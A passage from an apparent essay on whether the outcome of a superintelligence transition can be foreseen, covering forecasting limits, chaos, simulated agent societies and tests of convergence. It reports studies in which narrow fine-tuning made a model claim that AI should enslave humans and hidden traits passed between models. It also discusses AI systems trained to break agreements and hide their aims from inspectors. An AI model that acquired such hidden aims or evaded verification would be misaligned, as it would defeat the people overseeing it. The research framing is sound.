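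Lenski's bacteria behaved in much the same way. They were similarly fit in their usual broth but differed greatly in fitness on new sugars. BERT is tiny by current standards, and larger models may handle such sentences reliably. But a superintelligence would face many situations that its training didn't cover, and agreement in tests wouldn't guarantee agreement in those situations.

A little further training can also change a model's character. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which coding requests were answered with insecure code and no mention of its flaws. The retrained model gave disturbing answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The change didn't occur when the user in the training examples said the insecure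 code was for a class on security.

The original model's good behaviour was therefore easy to change. But narrow training on code gave it a whole set of villainous attitudes rather than making its answers random. That looks more like a shift from one stable pattern of behaviour to another than a drift with no stable patterns at all. The result also shows that the same underlying network can support very different characters, roughly as we would expect from the orthogonality thesis.

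### Common ancestors

The main difficulty in all these comparisons is that the models aren't independent. They learn from much of the same writing, their developers use similar methods, and text written by one model ends up in the training data of others. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping data causes the models' utilities to converge. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and contamination by machine-written text as possible causes of similar answers, but leave the question open. If shared training explains the similarity, a hundred similar models provide much less evidence for an attractor of intelligence than a hundred independent ones would.

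Models can inherit traits from other models in ways that are hard to see. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write long lists of numbers that never mentioned animals. A second model trained on those numbers named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different base models. A company could pass a preference on to a line of models without anyone intending it, and the preference would look like something that capable systems tend to develop.

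Someone would have to train capable systems on different material with different methods and compare their preferences to separate the two explanations. The comparison between vision and language models comes closest, but it covers how the models represent the world rather than what they prefer. Both kinds of training data also reflect human choices about which pictures to take and which texts to write.

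Even if AI models are alike because of a common cause, their likeness could still do a lot to determine our own future. If every leading company's models end up with nearly the same preferences, it matters less which company builds the first superintelligence. But the training text and methods that the companies share could have been different, so the outcome could look nearly fixed to people in the AI industry and still differ greatly between civilisations like ours.

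It is also unclear whether the common cause will last. Today's models get most of their values from human writing. If their successors learn mainly by trial and error on difficult tasks, human writing may shape their goals less, and differences in the tasks and rewards that companies use may shape them more. If they learn mostly from the output of earlier models, they could become even more alike, and a trait that arose by chance in one early model could spread to all of them.

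## How far can the outcome be foreseen?

Nobody can say in advance which accidental trait of an early model will spread to its successors. In 1998, when Hanson gathered comments on Vinge's essay, the main dispute was whether people could foresee anything else about what would follow a singularity. Vinge was used to critics who doubted that human-level machines were possible, but the commenters mostly attacked his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

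### A wall or a fog?

Vinge had compared people trying to understand posthumans to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they can't think abstractly, whereas human language and logic are general enough to describe a great variety of minds in outline. He added that a group of people can manage systems too complex for any one member, and pointed out how much people had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work. He thought our view of the future "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual" rather than ending at a sharp horizon.

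Hanson makes a good case that people could understand a superhuman mind if someone explained it to them. But a forecaster needs the explanation before the mind exists. A fourteenth-century physician could probably have followed a lecture on germs, but without one he could not have predicted vaccines. Vinge kept his intuition, though he admitted that a view like Hanson's had become more plausible to him. He still thought that progress in a superhuman world would be harder to know than past progress, which could be true even if some foresight remained possible.

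The physicist Michael Nielsen asked what "unknowable" was supposed to mean. In his view, people can predict an event to some degree whenever they have reason to give its possible results different probabilities. Nobody was certain before the 1996 American presidential election that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but it was the sensible bet. A forecaster can therefore make progress just by ruling things out, and Nielsen looked for things that no machine could do:

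- Relativity very probably forbids signals faster than light.
- No device can copy an unknown quantum state. Physicists proved this in 1982 from facts they had known since the 1920s, so familiar theories may contain other limits that nobody has noticed.
- No computer can efficiently solve Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of working out what an enormous logic circuit does from a short description of it. (Nielsen included quantum computers, but the standard proof covers only ordinary ones.)

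Limits like these rule out very little that most people care about, since relativity allows a galaxy full of either happy or miserable minds. Nielsen himself wasn't sure that anyone could say much about future social, political and economic institutions.

Bostrom noted that Vinge's claim of unpredictability is very strong, because it means that nobody could ever know about the outcome, not merely that people know little about it now. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make a singularity go well. Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would start a spherical wave of colonisation that spread at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also predicted that if several independent agents competed, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable.

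The colonisation wave is a reasonable guess for any agent that could use more resources, but it would be wrong if advanced civilisations turned inward, as Smart expects. The forecast also fits the absence of visible alien civilisations only if those that reach this stage are rare or very distant.

The prediction about competitors mostly concerns how they would respond to changes. If energy became scarcer, agents who had to economise would use less of it, whatever they were making. That is useful, but it doesn't show what they would make. Bostrom also suspected that there might not be several competitors. To predict what a superintelligence would use its resources for, he had to add an assumption about whose values would prevail, which led him to the track hypothesis.

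### Predicting the win without the moves

Yudkowsky later explained how someone could predict what a more intelligent agent will achieve without predicting what it will do. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he imagines the chess champion Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so for either man's next move he would guess the best move he could find himself. Yet he would confidently predict that Kasparov will win. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving her to the airport through a strange city expects to get there even though she can't predict any of the turns.

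*Vingean uncertainty* makes the point more precise with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. Suppose an observer assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make at every turn, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. The observer has the same expectations about each program's next move, but he expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. When Deep Blue makes a move he thought unlikely, he concludes that it found a better move than he did, whereas he would put the same move by RandomBlue down to bad luck. Knowing Deep Blue's goal therefore gives him information that his forecasts of single moves leave out.

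A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that this is neither mysterious nor unique to intelligence. Anyone can predict the temperature of a room with a thermostat set to 20°C, but nobody can predict when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and the number of guests. The comparison shows that such a forecast works only if the forecaster knows the setting, the heater is strong enough for the coldest night, and nobody else is trying to change the setting.

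Kasparov's game meets these conditions. The rules of chess define winning, his record shows how strong he is, and his opponent is weaker. If he played an equal, nobody could predict the winner from the players' goals alone. A forecaster faces the same difficulty with several evenly matched superintelligences.

When a single agent dominates, most of the difficulty in foreseeing the outcome is finding out that agent's goal. In the earlier example with four equally likely goals, knowing the strong agent's goal removed nearly all the uncertainty about the outcome.

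Even if we know a machine's goal, much of the outcome may be hard to foresee. Bostrom pointed out that it might be hard to compute which arrangement of matter best satisfies a goal. Someone could be sure that a machine would create as much pleasure as possible and still have no idea what the result would look like. Side effects are also hard to foresee. A passenger whose friend is driving her to the airport may know that she will get there, but not whether her friend will hit a cyclist on the way. If humanity is in the cyclist's position, the side effects matter far more to us than whether the machine reaches its goal.

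### What the arguments for unpredictability rule out

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) claims to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict a superintelligence's actions, even if they know its final goals. He argues by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict the machine's decisions, she could make the same decisions herself, so she would be as intelligent as the machine. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

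This argument applies only to someone who predicts every decision with her own mind. A beginner can often predict that a grandmaster will recapture a queen. An engineer with a copy of the machine's program could run it on another computer to see what it decides, without being a genius herself. In a very simple domain such as noughts and crosses, people already know the best moves, so no machine can surprise them by playing better.

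Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can beat chance, and that outcomes may be easier to predict than actions. He cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to fixed rules. For some of these, the only way to find the exact pattern is to run every step, but Israeli and Goldenfeld found simpler rules that reproduce the large-scale behaviour. Yampolskiy also concludes that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals, although he calls such machines unpredictable.

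His argument therefore implies that no one can predict every move a superintelligence will make. This makes it harder for engineers to guarantee that a machine is safe, but it has little bearing on which end state the machine would bring about.

The philosopher Karl Popper made a more general argument, summarised in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). The growth of knowledge strongly influences history, but nobody can predict by scientific methods what they will discover later, because anyone who could state the discovery now would already have made it. So nobody can predict the parts of history that depend on future discoveries. Popper thought this applied to calculating machines as well as people, in which case even a superintelligence couldn't foresee its own results.

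He accepted that this left room for some predictions, such as an economist's prediction that certain things would happen under certain conditions. The argument also doesn't rule out predicting that someone will make a discovery, only predicting its content. Physicists can reasonably expect to find out what dark matter is without knowing what the answer will be.

Two things could weaken Popper's argument about a singularity. If many different discoveries would lead to the same end state, a forecaster doesn't need to know which ones people or machines will make. And if inventions eventually run out, as Bostrom's technological completion conjecture implies, a mature civilisation might be much easier to predict than ours.

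David Roden (2018) raises a more radical objection in *Disconnection at the Limit*. He denies that any theory of agency applies to all possible agents, which threatens the idea that a superintelligence must have a goal that humans could identify. His main example is a *hyperplastic* agent, which can make arbitrarily fine changes to its own structure without losing the ability to make more. If mental states depend on physical states, but nobody can infer one from the other, a hyperplastic agent could never work out what a change to itself would make it believe or want. The concepts of belief and desire would then be useless to it, and Roden argues that humans couldn't use them to interpret it either.

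In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2013) argued that we can learn how posthumans differ from us only after they appear. He suggested, for example, that minds sharing a rich, wordless form of thought might lose language, and with it any beliefs that a sentence could express. A review of his 2014 book *Posthuman Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews attributes to him the view that neither pure reasoning nor experience sets a limit on how strange posthuman experience could be.

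If Roden is right, no analysis of concepts can guarantee that our successors will have recognisable goals, and Yudkowsky's method would fail for any that don't. But this doesn't make such agents likely. Roden calls hyperplasticity an ideal limit and says that a significant degree of it may be impossible in worlds like ours. A real agent could also test a change on a copy of itself and watch how the copy behaved. If it wanted to protect anything, it would have reason to avoid changes it couldn't test. Nielsen's physical limits would apply to it in any case.

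### How fast errors grow

A forecast can also fail for a more ordinary reason, which is that nobody measures the present exactly. Suppose an error starts at ε₀ and grows exponentially at a rate *k*. If the forecaster can tolerate an error of Δ, the forecast is good enough until

T = ln(Δ/ε₀) / *k*.

The *prediction horizon* is the time it takes for an initial error to grow to the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Suppose the error grows exponentially at a rate of 1 per year, starting at 0.000001 of the full range of possibilities, and the tolerance is 0.1 of that range. The horizon is then ln 100,000, or about 11.5 years. Measuring a thousand times as precisely would add only ln 1,000, or about 6.9 years. Adding ten years would require measuring about 22,000 times as precisely.

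Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, describes the same problem in weather forecasting, where small measurement errors grow until the forecast is useless. He thinks forecasts about human societies face similar limits, so a superintelligence might have less of an advantage there than some people expect. But he adds that the existence of limits doesn't imply that humans are already close to them.

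If everything happened a hundred times as quickly, *k* would be 100 per year and the forecast horizon would shrink from 11.5 years to six weeks. But if the outcome also became locked in a hundred times sooner, the forecaster would be no worse off, because the errors would grow by the same factor before then.

Economic systems can have a horizon of this kind too. Sandberg describes a model by Hamacher in which the quantity on sale sets the price, and producers then use that price to decide how much to supply next:

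*p*ₜ₊₁ = D(*q*ₜ), *q*ₜ₊₁ = S⁻¹(*p*ₜ₊₁).

Here D gives the price buyers will pay for a quantity *q*, and S⁻¹ gives the quantity producers will supply at a price *p*. Depending on the shapes of D and S, the market may settle at one price, cycle between several or fluctuate chaotically. In the chaotic case, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Hamacher found that a horizon became more likely as he adjusted the model to imitate new products replacing old ones.

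A trader in Hamacher's chaotic market couldn't predict the price thirty steps ahead, but she could learn the range in which it moves. If every path leads to one end state, errors about that state shrink with time. The figure of 11.5 years is only an illustration, because nobody has measured *k* for a civilisation.

### When small errors change the end state

A different limit applies to predicting which end state a system will reach. For example, if an iron bob swings on a string above three magnets, friction eventually brings it to rest near one of them, so the three possible end states are known beforehand. On a map that colours each starting position by the magnet where the bob ends up, some large areas have a single colour. Elsewhere, the colours form stripes within stripes, however far one zooms in. Mathematicians call a boundary like this *fractal*.

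If a forecaster knows the bob's starting position only to within a distance ε, some starts are uncertain because other positions within that distance lead to a different magnet. In *Final state sensitivity* (1983), Celso Grebogi, Steven McDonald, Edward Ott and James Yorke showed that, for small errors, the share of uncertain starts is proportional to

ε^*a*,

where *a* is the number of dimensions of the space of starting states minus the dimension of the boundary. A smooth boundary has an *a* of 1, so halving the error halves the uncertain share. A fractal boundary can have a much smaller *a*. If *a* is 0.1, the forecaster has to reduce the error by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to halve the uncertain share. If 40% of starts were uncertain, a millionfold improvement in precision would still leave 10% uncertain. With a smooth boundary, the same improvement would leave 0.00004%.

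A civilisation might be in this situation if a few groups with well-known aims were competing for control. But crude measurements are enough to forecast where a bob will end up if it starts well inside one of the large single-coloured areas. Nobody knows whether the boundaries between humanity's possible futures are fractal, or how close the world is to a boundary.

The model also assumes that nobody touches the bob. Someone holding the string can bring it to rest over any magnet she likes without knowing where it started. Similarly, a group powerful enough to decide the outcome of a singularity could forecast it well by controlling it, while everyone else was still guessing.

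### The forecasting record

Sotala reproduces a 1992 list by the psychologist James Shanteau of experts who perform well and experts who don't. Weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants are in the first group, and stockbrokers, intelligence analysts and parole officers are in the second. Weather forecasters repeat the same task and soon learn whether they were right. Someone who forecasts the long-run result of a singularity gets no practice, and may have to wait millions of years to learn whether the forecast was right.

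The evidence about long-range political forecasts is limited but gives some hope. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Philip Tetlock and colleagues graded forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. Both questions concern things that rarely change, so they are easier than questions about an upheaval.

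Forecasts about AI have often been right about what would happen but wrong about when. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but Deep Blue didn't beat Kasparov until 1997. Forecasts have also been wrong about what would happen. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, but Deep Blue could only play chess.

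Growth models help explain why dates are so hard to predict. The model in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) reaches its singularity after 25 periods if nothing disturbs it. With random shocks, some simulations took nearly 200 periods and others hadn't reached it when they ended at 200. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) warns against relying heavily on dates that come from fitting a curve to past growth, because they can have very wide error bars and the curve leaves out the external limits that would slow growth. Versions of the models that advance in separate steps, as many real processes do, have no singularity.

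In a famous 1960 forecast, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Sandberg notes that the population stopped following this kind of curve around 1970. It is now a little over eight billion and growing by less than 1% a year.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five well-known predictions and concluded that experts are generally overconfident and have a poor record on dates. One was the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which expressed hope for significant progress in a single summer on problems such as language and abstraction. Another was Omohundro's argument about basic AI drives. It gives no date, so researchers can test it on any sufficiently capable system, whenever one arrives.

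More recent forecasts have erred in the other direction, by underestimating progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions, about AI progress and long-run risks. Its report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) graded their forecasts on the questions that had been settled by then. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July of that year. Both groups had also underestimated progress on several standard tests.

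These questions were about how soon AI would reach a given level, so the answers provide little evidence about whether the same people can judge what powerful systems will do. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The institute found no clear link between accuracy on the near-term questions and views about extinction, so the early results don't show which group to trust on the larger question. Vaguer forecasts of the kind of outcome are also easier to get right. A prediction only that machines will one day surpass people can never be proved wrong, because it sets no deadline, and even if correct, it leaves out what the machines will do.

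## What observations would tell the two cases apart in advance?

An account of whether the future is open or fixed can be tested before lock-in only if it rules out something that people could observe by then. The table compares three accounts. In the first, nearly every path leads to one dominant attractor. In the second, there are a few attractors, and early events determine which one is reached. In the third, a wide range of lasting outcomes is possible, with no strong pull towards any of them.

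| Test | One dominant attractor | A few attractors | A wide range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated AI societies with varied starts | Nearly all end in the same state | They end in a few clusters | New end states keep appearing as runs are added |
| Disturbing a system | It returns to its old course even after a large push | It returns after a small push and switches after a large one | It stays roughly where the push left it |
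| Growth penalty for holding a value | Large for all but one set of values | Small for a few different sets of values | Close to zero for most values |
| Separate groups reflecting at length | The gaps between groups shrink towards zero | Groups gather around a few views | The gaps persist or grow |
| Power and commitments | Many rivals compete and can't verify promises | One group, or a few, gains a lasting lead | Many groups make agreements that protect their differences |
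| Alien civilisations | All look alike | They fall into a few types | They vary greatly |

An attractor needn't pass every test in its column. If competition drives civilisations to one end state, for example, growth penalties should be large, but groups that reflect could still disagree for ever. Researchers also have to choose the level of description before they look at the results.

### Running an artificial society many times

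Researchers could start many societies of AI agents with different values, resources and rules, and record how each one ends. A run takes days or weeks, so they could easily have this evidence before lock-in.

Alisch, Murthy and colleagues ran one such society ten times in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026). It had fifty language-model agents, each with its own persona and memory, who could message one another on three platforms and had no set task. In every run, the agents contacted almost everyone at first and then settled into a few lasting pairs. Of 37 measures of the society, 32 were stable across the runs. Some of the same pairs formed in different runs more often than chance or the sociability of individual agents would explain.

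This looks like convergence, but all ten runs started identically, so, as with Lenski's bacteria, they can show how much chance matters but not how much the starting point does. When the team used other underlying models, the societies often changed. For example, agents running on Gemini 3.8 Flash or GLM-4.5-Air kept more lasting partners than the original agents, which ran on a Qwen model. The same pairs re-formed more often than the stricter chance baseline only in the original set-up. Chance therefore seems to matter rather little in these societies, while the choice of model matters a good deal.

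A more direct test of contingency is whether interaction makes a small difference grow or shrink. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. They wrote the same persona in two formats, one plain and one more descriptive. Pairs of GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time with the plain version and 23.0% with the descriptive one, a difference of 75 percentage points. Against opponents that followed simple fixed rules, changing the format shifted cooperation by an average of 27 points. Interaction also enlarged the effect for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but reduced it for DeepSeek.

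If the wording of a persona can do this, a simulated civilisation may mostly reflect its builders' choices. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that even open-ended simulations contain design choices that shape the outcome. *TerraLingua* (2026) comes closer to what the test needs because its agents reproduce, compete for limited resources and leave a lasting culture, but it describes diverse behaviour as hard to sustain in such societies. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) attributes such uniformity to training on mainstream patterns.

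To find the cause of a pattern, researchers can remove the suspected cause and see what changes. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) recommends roughly this approach, with checks across several models and wordings. If competition is supposed to drive every society to the same end state, researchers could switch it off in half the runs. If those societies still reach that state, the explanation probably lies in the agents' training.

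Even a well-designed simulation uses agents much weaker than a superintelligence. Researchers could repeat it with each new generation of models and publish a prediction for the next one before its release. If the end states became more alike as the agents became more capable, and the predictions kept coming true, that would be some reason to expect the trend to continue up to superintelligence. The trend could still break, as the trend towards conformity did in the newest Claude models. Some differences may also appear only when an agent has enough power to act on its goals, or can tell a simulation from the real world.

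### How much are ten runs worth?

Suppose an attractor account names state A before the runs begin and gives it a probability of 0.9 in each. A contingent account gives A a probability of 0.25. Ten independent runs then produce A nine times. The *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable the two accounts made this result, is

(0.9⁹ × 0.1) / (0.25⁹ × 0.75) ≈ 13,500.

Someone who began by thinking the attractor account ten times less likely than its rival should now think it about 1,350 times more likely.

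But if all ten runs share one cause, such as the same base model, they may count as a single observation of A. The ratio is then 0.9/0.25, or 3.6, and the same person should give the attractor account a probability of about 26%. If the runs came from three separately trained families of models and each family counted as one observation of A, the ratio would be 3.6³, or about 47. Seven more runs from the same three families would add very little.

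It also matters a great deal that A was named beforehand. Suppose there are four possible states. On a vaguer attractor account, one state has a probability of 0.9 and the other three share the remaining 0.1 equally, but the account doesn't specify which state is the likely one. Nine A's in ten independent runs would still favour this account over its rival by about 3,400 to 1. But a single observation of A wouldn't favour it at all, because both accounts gave A a probability of 0.25 before the run.

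We can observe only one run of history, so if our civilisation ends in state A, that alone can't show whether other civilisations like ours would have ended there too. The view that the outcome is fixed gains support only if someone names the outcome in advance and is right, and with these numbers that support is still only 3.6 to 1.

### Pushing a system and watching it recover

We can watch what happens after a shock, even though we can't rerun history. For example, suppose each of the three urns from earlier holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, and someone adds 20 red ones, raising the share of red to 58%. In the balancing urn, the expected share falls back to 50.1% by the time the urn holds 1,000 balls. In the copying urn, the expected share stays at 58%. In the majority urn, the next ball has a 62% chance of being red, so red's lead tends to grow.

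For AI, the shock might be the failure of a leading company, a sudden ban or the recall of a popular model. Researchers could record which features of the industry return to their former course and how quickly. They could also disturb simulated societies. When Alisch and colleagues gave agents one another's memories, the recipients' behaviour moved about 60% of the way towards the donors'. A more useful experiment for this question would change the memories of a tenth of the agents in a society and test whether the society as a whole recovered.

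Recovery from a small push shows that the system is near a stable state, or attractor. There may be other attractors, but only a larger push or a different starting point would reveal them. Nobody can safely try very large pushes on a real civilisation, so this test is much better at detecting a wide range of outcomes than at distinguishing one attractor from several.

The speed of recovery might give a warning that a system is about to leave its valley. If a small displacement shrinks as e^(−*kt*), *k* is the recovery rate. When random shocks of strength σ keep disturbing the system, its variance is

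σ²/(2*k*),

and the correlation between its state now and its state one unit of time later is e^(−*k*). If the valley flattens and *k* drops from 1 to 0.25, the variance quadruples and the correlation rises from 0.37 to 0.78. Scientists call this *critical slowing down*, and ecologists and climate researchers have tried to use it to predict sudden transitions. In a civilisation, one might look for prices, alliances or norms that take longer and longer to settle after each disturbance.

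Field evidence gives little reason to rely on critical slowing down as a warning sign. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, studied ten beehives in northern Italy, five of which collapsed after a mite infestation. They scored each signal on how well it separated the hives that collapsed from the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Rising variance scored 0.32 on daily temperatures and 0.53 on readings taken every twenty minutes. Rising correlation scored 0.48 and 0.38. A fall in average temperature did slightly better, at 0.57 and 0.66. Ten hives are too few to measure these scores precisely, but the team's simulations also suggested that the signals would need about four years of data to become statistically significant. If a singularity took only months, there might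 not be enough data in time.

False alarms can also make the method look better than it is. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated populations under constant conditions, and some died out purely by chance. Many of the 266 collapses they examined showed rising variance and correlation beforehand, because a run of bad luck can look like slow recovery. Testing warning signals only on famous collapses will therefore overstate their success. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) adds that any unusually large fluctuation can mislead in this way, even if the system recovers from it.

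A real transition can also approach with hardly any visible warning. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) models an observer who sees a mixture of the part of the system that is losing stability and other parts that fluctuate as usual. The variance of the unstable part is inversely proportional to the square root of the remaining distance to the transition. If the observer sees only the unstable part, an alarm set to sound when the total variance has risen by half will sound when the system is 56% of the way to the transition. If the variance of the other parts starts out a hundred times as large as that of the unstable part, the same alarm will sound when the system is 99.96% of the way there.

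A true alarm would suggest that the present state is becoming less stable, which fits a world with a few attractors better than one already deep in a single valley. It would not show what comes next. *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026), a study of students practising mathematics, likewise says that slow recovery reflects weakening stability but not the direction of the coming change.

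### What does it cost to hold a value?

Competition can drive civilisations towards one end state only if most values slow down those who hold them. To measure this slowdown, researchers could give matched groups of AI-run companies the same resources, require half of the groups to follow some value, such as never deceiving a customer, and compare their growth.

The importance of the result depends on how long competition will last. If holders of a value grow more slowly than their rivals by *s* per year, their odds against those rivals fall by a factor of e^(*sT*) after *T* years. A difference of 1% a year reduces the odds by about 10% in ten years, but by a factor of about 22,000 in a thousand. A dominant attractor becomes likely if *sT* is much greater than 1 for every set of values except one. If lock-in might end the competition within decades, only large differences in growth matter.

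That makes the test more practical, because small penalties are hard to detect. If companies' annual growth rates have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a trial needs about 1,600 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point penalty. A ten-point penalty needs only about 16 in each group. Real companies could provide evidence about large penalties before lock-in. Simulations could provide bigger samples, but their designers would decide what the market rewarded.

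Part of any penalty may come from the difficulty of building a machine that holds the value, and better methods could remove that part. The rest comes from the value itself, as when an honest company loses profit because it won't lie. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and his co-authors expect that values will constrain what AI systems can do much less than they constrain humans if people solve alignment. They add that differences in values affect who wins only when the rivals start roughly equal. A coalition that is already dominant could withstand a considerable penalty.

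Testing values one at a time could also be misleading. *the past and future of good and evil*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, claims that a civilisation can preserve an unusual trait, such as open inquiry, only by including it in a cultural package that competes well as a whole. A value that reduces annual growth by one percentage point could survive alongside a practice that adds two. The trials should therefore compare whole packages. If several very different packages grew equally fast, that would be evidence for there being a few attractors.

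### Groups that reflect apart

Agreement within one group of thinkers may show only that its members have influenced one another. A useful test would therefore use many groups that start with different moral views, have no contact with each other, and hear the same arguments in different orders. Researchers would measure the gaps between the groups' conclusions at regular intervals.

A shrinking gap between the groups does not show that they will eventually agree. Suppose two groups start 40 points apart on some scale, and the gap falls by 15 points in the first year and 7.5 in the second. If the yearly fall keeps halving, the gap will shrink by at most 30 points in total, and the groups will always be at least 10 points apart. Seeing this pattern takes at least three measurements, and many more if the results are noisy.

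Gaps that shrink towards zero from many starting points would favour a dominant attractor among minds that reflect and act on their conclusions. Groups gathering around several views would favour a few attractors, and gaps that stay the same or widen would favour a wide range. Human groups could reflect for only a few years before an early lock-in. AI groups could go through far more argument in that time, but groups built from one model would share its training, so they might count as only one observation, like the ten simulated runs. Agreement between humans and several kinds of AI that had learned from different material would be the most informative result.

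### Leads, treaties and points of no return

Nobody has to wait for a finished experiment to see whether power is concentrating. Useful measures include each group's share of computing power, advanced chips, military force and the most capable AI systems. If the shares are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the effective number of powers is

1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …).

Ten equal groups give 10. If one group has 70% and three others have 10% each, the effective number is only 1.9.

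If the number of competing groups falls towards one, a permanent race becomes less likely and the outcome depends more on what the leading group wants. That would count against an attractor that works through competition, but it would have little bearing on one that works through reflection, since the leading group might reflect and reach the same view as anyone else.

In *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, Takahashi (2023) analyses how a temporary lead could become permanent. He describes four possible futures: a singleton, a world of several superintelligent powers that might still produce a singleton, an "ecosystem" of interdependent machines that none of them can dominate, and a world where machines never become able to act without human instructions. He lists six constraints that determine which one occurs, including whether machines can work without instructions,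 whether they can improve their own design without more computing power, and how fast they can rebuild their hardware.

Takahashi argues that a small lead in intelligence usually won't be enough to dominate. Many prediction problems get so much harder as they grow that each doubling of computing power brings only a small, fixed gain. But a group that gets ahead by luck could make its lead permanent if it gained a decisive advantage before the others caught up. He calls this a "frozen accident".

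Observers could compare how long rivals take to match the leading system with how long the leader would need to turn its lead into control. If rivals catch up in six months and gaining control would take three years, the lead will probably disappear. If faster self-improvement cut the three years to three months, the leader could gain control before rivals caught up, so an accident could determine who rules. People can measure the catch-up time by comparing successive AI systems. The time needed to gain control is much harder to estimate because no group has ever turned such a lead into control. Takahashi's four futures also leave open what the powerful will do.

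If several powers remain, we next need to know whether they can verify one another's promises. Researchers could test this by secretly training some AI systems to break an agreement and asking inspectors to find them. Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance of catching any one disloyal system, and a power needs twenty of them to cheat. All twenty would escape about 1% of the time if the chances are independent, but they might all escape 80% of the time if they are copies with the same hidden flaw.

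Reliable verification would let rivals stop competing and keep their different aims, so a wide range of outcomes, or at least a few, would be more likely to remain possible. If verification kept failing while power remained dispersed, competition would be more likely to push rivals toward the same outcome whatever their aims. Verification could be tested before lock-in, but a method that works on today's systems might fail on more capable ones that have learned to hide their aims.

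The warning could still come too late. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill suggests that the point of no return might come well before anyone can make a regime last. He thinks the founders of the United States may already have passed it for some of their values, which their constitution helped preserve for more than two centuries. If the United States led the development of superintelligence and built those values into lasting institutions, the founders would have influenced the far future without having any of the technology that made their influence permanent. An observer measuring the concentration of world power in 1790 would have seen nothing unusual.

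### What can an empty sky show?

Other civilisations would provide the independent cases that our own history can't. Astronomers could look for the waste heat of structures built around stars, or for regions where the stars look altered. They have found no accepted sign of either.

If every advanced civilisation turns inward, as Smart's hypothesis implies, we are certain to observe silence. Suppose instead that the outcome is contingent, and each civilisation has a 50% chance of becoming visible. If ten civilisations have reached this stage close enough for us to see them, the chance that all ten stay invisible is about one in a thousand. Silence would then favour Smart's hypothesis over contingency by about 1,000 to 1.

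But nobody knows that there are ten civilisations. If there is a 50% chance that there are none, the probability of silence under the contingent account is just over 50%, and the ratio drops to about 2 to 1. However many civilisations there might otherwise be, the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the probability that there are none. Silence is even less useful for distinguishing the contingent account from an attractor in which every civilisation expands visibly, because the probability of silence under that attractor is 50%, almost the same.

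Our own position biases the evidence. If an expanding civilisation had reached the Solar System long ago, humans might never have evolved, so observers like us are more likely to find themselves in regions that no such civilisation has reached. Fast expansion is also hard to detect before it reaches us. If a civilisation set out from a billion light-years away at 99% of the speed of light, it would arrive only about ten million years after the first light from its departure, so we would see nothing for the first 99% of its journey.

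Discovering another civilisation would be much more informative than continued silence. It could happen before lock-in, but no one can arrange that. One visible civilisation would show that not all of them turn inward. If we found several that had developed separately, we might learn whether they use energy and matter in similar ways. Learning what they valued from their waste heat would be much harder.
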